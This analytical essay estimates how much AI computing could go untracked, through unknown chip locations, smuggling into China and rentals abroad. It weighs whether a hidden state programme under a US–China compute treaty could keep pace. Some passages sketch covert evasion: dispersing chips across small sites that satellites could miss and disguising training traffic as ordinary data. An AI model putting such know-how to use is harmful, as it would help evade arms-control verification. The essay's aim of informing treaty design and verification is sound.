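The figures also describe the end of 2025. Epoch AI's database of large sites now covers 15.7 GW of IT power and an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing. At 1.1 million H100e per gigawatt, the average for the five largest sites, the world would have about 38 million H100e in December 2026. If the missing share is still 5%, it has grown from a million H100e to almost 2 million.

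A chip's location can be unknown even when its owner is known. Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that rents Nvidia chips to Chinese customers, imported at least 136,000 of them, but Nvidia counted only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The location of the other 50,000 was unknown.

### What smuggling adds

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100e into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The estimate combines two methods:

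1. Epoch AI added up the chips in indictments and press investigations, which came to nearly 300,000 H100e. It then allowed for false allegations and for smuggling that nobody had detected, assuming that about a quarter comes to light. This gave 530,000.
2. It multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the number of chips each might sell in a year, then added chips that buyers had imported without a dealer. This gave 700,000.

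In the first method, two cases account for almost 90% of the alleged total, so one more large case could change the estimate considerably. One is Megaspeed. In the other, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips.

An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk reached a similar estimate of 452,000 H100e, with a range that overlaps Epoch AI's. C4ADS (2026), a research organisation that investigates illicit trade, examined six months of government records and says its findings almost certainly understate the number of diverted chips.

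The smuggling estimates are therefore compatible with a missing million, although the top of Epoch AI's range is well above it. But smuggled chips don't amount to a secret programme. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 at a time, and most buyers presumably use them for ordinary business. A government that wanted 500,000 smuggled H100e would have to take them from many companies, whose staff would notice.

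Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that smuggled and remotely used chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing. Rented chips would be a poor choice for a secret programme, because their foreign owner could see how heavily the customer used them and could cut off access.

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that US policymakers are increasingly interested in location verification, which lets regulators check where a chip is. A smuggler could keep a chip offline so that it never responded to a check. Regulators would then know that the chip was missing but not where it had gone, and even that would make their accounting of chips more accurate.

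### AI 2040's estimate

In the AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, an agreement between the United States and China begins in 2029, and each country then needs to know where the other's chips are. The project estimates that investigators could locate 98.5% of them.

In Astral Codex Ten's summary of the method, most chips are in data centres too large to hide easily, and investigators trace others through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project assumes that China cheats as much as it can and hides the remaining 1.5% of its computing. In one branch of the scenario, this hidden programme has about 500,000 H100e, when the world has about 200 million.

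The figures are consistent. If 500,000 H100e is 1.5% of China's total, China has about 33 million, or a sixth of a world stock of about 200 million. That world figure is plausible. The AI Futures Project's *Compute Forecast* projected that the world's stock would grow 2.25-fold a year from about 10 million H100e in March 2025. That implies 18 million at the end of 2025, slightly below Epoch AI's count, and a little over 200 million by the start of 2029.

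The assumption that investigators would find 98.5% of China's chips looks optimistic. Researchers using public information have traced 78% of the world's computing to an owner, and a missing million would bring that to 95%. Governments could demand far better records, but sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips, which made up about a third of China's computing at the end of 2025. Those chips alone would be 2% of China's projected stock in 2029, though they would be several years old by then. If investigators missed 5% of China's chips instead of 1.5%, the hidden project would have about 1.7 million H100e.

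### What 500,000 H100e could train

With chips as efficient as those at Abilene, the project would need about half a gigawatt:

500,000 ÷ 1.24 million per GW ≈ 0.40 GW of IT power

0.40 × 1.3 ≈ 0.52 GW of facility power

At the efficiency of Huawei's site at Horinger, it would need 1.05 GW of IT power and about 1.4 GW of facility power. In 100 days at 30% of peak speed, it could do:

500,000 × 2 × 10¹⁵ × 0.30 × 8.64 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

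That is about five times the computation used for Grok 4. But if the largest runs have kept growing fivefold a year since Grok 4 came out, a record run at the end of 2026 would take about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, twice what the hidden project could do. If the trend continued, a record run at the start of 2029 would take 1.4 × 10²⁹ FLOP, more than 50 times what the hidden project could do.

Comparing chip counts gives a similar result. Epoch AI projected in November 2025 that the largest training run two years later could use around 2.5 million H100e, five times the hidden project's total.

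*Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the US think tank CSIS, argues that a country's total number of chips matters less than whether it can concentrate enough of them in one laboratory. This is a reason to take a hidden pool of chips seriously even if it is a small share of the world's computing. But the number of chips needed keeps rising. CSIS compared China's supply with a cluster of about 100,000 chips in Memphis, and Colossus 2 now has the equivalent of 1.48 million H100s.

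### Splitting the project into small sites

A single site of this size would be easy to see, so the operator might spread the hardware across sites of around 10 MW or less, which satellites could miss. The table shows how many sites 500,000 H100e would need.

| IT power per site | Sites at Abilene's efficiency | Sites at Horinger's efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW | 40 | 105 |
| 3 MW | 135 | 350 |
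| 1 MW | 400 | 1,050 |

Suppose that the sites train a model with a trillion parameters and take 4.8 seconds per step, as in Epoch AI's 10 GW design. Sending an update after every step, at 16 bits per parameter, would take:

16 terabits ÷ 4.8 seconds ≈ 3.3 terabits per second

Every site would need dedicated fibre and expensive switches, and the construction could attract attention. With a low-communication method that exchanges updates every 500 steps, at 4 bits per parameter, the figure is much lower:

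4 terabits ÷ 2,400 seconds ≈ 1.7 gigabits per second

A 10-gigabit-per-second business connection could carry that even if combining the updates doubled the traffic. A state that controls its own telephone and internet companies could probably disguise the traffic as ordinary data.

Splitting the training between sites would waste some of the computing. Epoch AI's earlier estimates put the loss at a third for eight sites and about five-sixths for 10,000. A curve through those two points gives a loss of about half for 40 sites and 60% for 105. With 40 sites, the operator would be left with the equivalent of 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The loss could be smaller for a model this large, but the curve extends far beyond the published tests.

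The operator would also have to keep every site secret. For an even chance of hiding all 40 for ten years, the risk of discovery at each site would have to stay below about 0.17% a year, assuming the risks are independent. They probably wouldn't be, since the sites would share suppliers, engineers and software, and investigators who found one could follow those connections to the others.

The operator might do better to pretrain at one or two larger sites and use the small ones for reinforcement learning rollouts and experiments. That would avoid most of the wasted computing, but the operator would have to hide the larger sites.

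### Would the project fall behind?

The AI Futures Project expects a hidden programme to progress slowly because AI research needs computing for experiments as well as for final training runs. In its scenario, about half of the world's 200 million H100e go to AI research, which is 200 times what the hidden programme has. It calculates that the hidden programme would need more than a decade to start an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve themselves faster and faster.

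Better algorithms could shorten that time. If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halved every year, a programme that can do one-fiftieth of the computation in a record run from early 2029 could match that run's model in less than six years. If the requirement fell by two-thirds a year, it would take less than four years.

In an open race, the leaders would be far ahead by then. Under Plan A, the United States and China hold their models below an agreed ceiling, and in the mid-2030s they pause at about the level of the best human experts. A hidden programme could catch up during that pause. Astral Codex Ten accepts a version of this problem, saying that once university-scale hardware is enough to train a dangerous AI, countries that don't trust each other can no longer make a reliable deal.

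Plan A requires companies to publish their AI research, so a cheating state could use their algorithms in a hidden programme without spying or inventing its own. To limit this, the AI Futures Project proposes getting most progress from adding chips instead of improving algorithms. A hidden programme would then have fewer ideas to copy, and its share of the world's computing would shrink as the legal stock of chips grew.

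Readers disputed this when discussing the AI Futures Project's announcement. One argued that controls on large data centres can't prevent disaster if researchers are still free to publish a far more efficient algorithm, and proposed criminal penalties for spreading such knowledge. Others replied that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on large amounts of computing, and that the plan already includes measures to slow the rest. Someone on the project's side replied that restricting what researchers can say would also make it harder for the public to judge how dangerous AI is.

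The same critic wanted Chinese officials in American laboratories and American officials in Chinese ones. Another participant pointed out that both governments would then learn of any extremely efficient algorithm, and either could run it in secret.

Another critic would do the opposite of Plan A and restrict the supply of chips, which would also slow the improvement of algorithms. The critic thinks this might delay superintelligence by 15–30 years. It would also make hidden chips more important, because 500,000 H100e is about 1.3% of the world's computing power today but would be only 0.25% if the total grew to 200 million H100e.

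The AI Futures Project's argument is convincing for the first few years, when a 200-fold disadvantage in research computing would be very hard to overcome. Its estimate of more than a decade is much less certain, because it depends on how well governments can slow the spread of better algorithms.

### How low would a treaty have to set its limit?

A treaty has to set a low limit on training compute to account for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues proposed a treaty in 2025 to prevent superintelligence until developers can build it safely. As Koopmanschap and Barten summarise it, the treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, monitor those above 10²² FLOP and concentrate chips in monitored sites. Its threshold for monitoring a cluster is 16 H100s.

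Marin, the open-science training run on 11 racks of Nvidia chips, would break that ban. Other proposals would set the limit at 10²⁵ or 10²⁷ FLOP. The table shows how long hidden clusters would take to reach each limit, again assuming they run at 30% of peak speed.

| Hidden cluster | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 3.3 years | 33 years | 3,300 years |
| 1,000 H100e | 19 days | 6 months | 53 years |
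| 10,000 H100e | 2 days | 19 days | 5 years |
| 500,000 H100e | 1 hour | 9 hours | 39 days |

With a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors could concentrate on sites above 10,000 H100e, which satellites can often find, although an operator could still link several smaller sites. With a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cluster of 1,000 H100e could exceed it in under three weeks, and its cooling equipment would look like a supermarket's. Scher and colleagues' treaty would therefore have to rely mainly on tracking chips.

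### Is power or chips scarcer?

For China, the country that AI 2040 imagines cheating, chips are much scarcer than power:

| What 500,000 H100e would require | Compared with |
|---|---|
| 1.4 GW of facility power, at Horinger's efficiency | 0.1% of China's average generation in 2025 |
| 660,000 Ascend 910C chips | 73% of all those Huawei had sold by March 2026 |
| 500,000 H100e of new Huawei chips | 57% of Huawei's expected output in 2026 |
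| 500,000 H100e of smuggled chips | 76% of the estimated total smuggled by the end of 2025 |

Taking that many chips would leave Chinese AI companies visibly short, while diverting the power would barely affect the grid if the operator spread the load over many places. The United States has many more chips, but its companies' sales records and stock market filings would make a large diversion hard to hide.

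Diverted chips could become easier to hide if Chinese factories expand. In Epoch AI's optimistic scenario, Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100e in 2030, and 500,000 would be only 3–4% of that output. Without inspectors in the factories, foreign investigators would find it hard to notice such a small share going missing.
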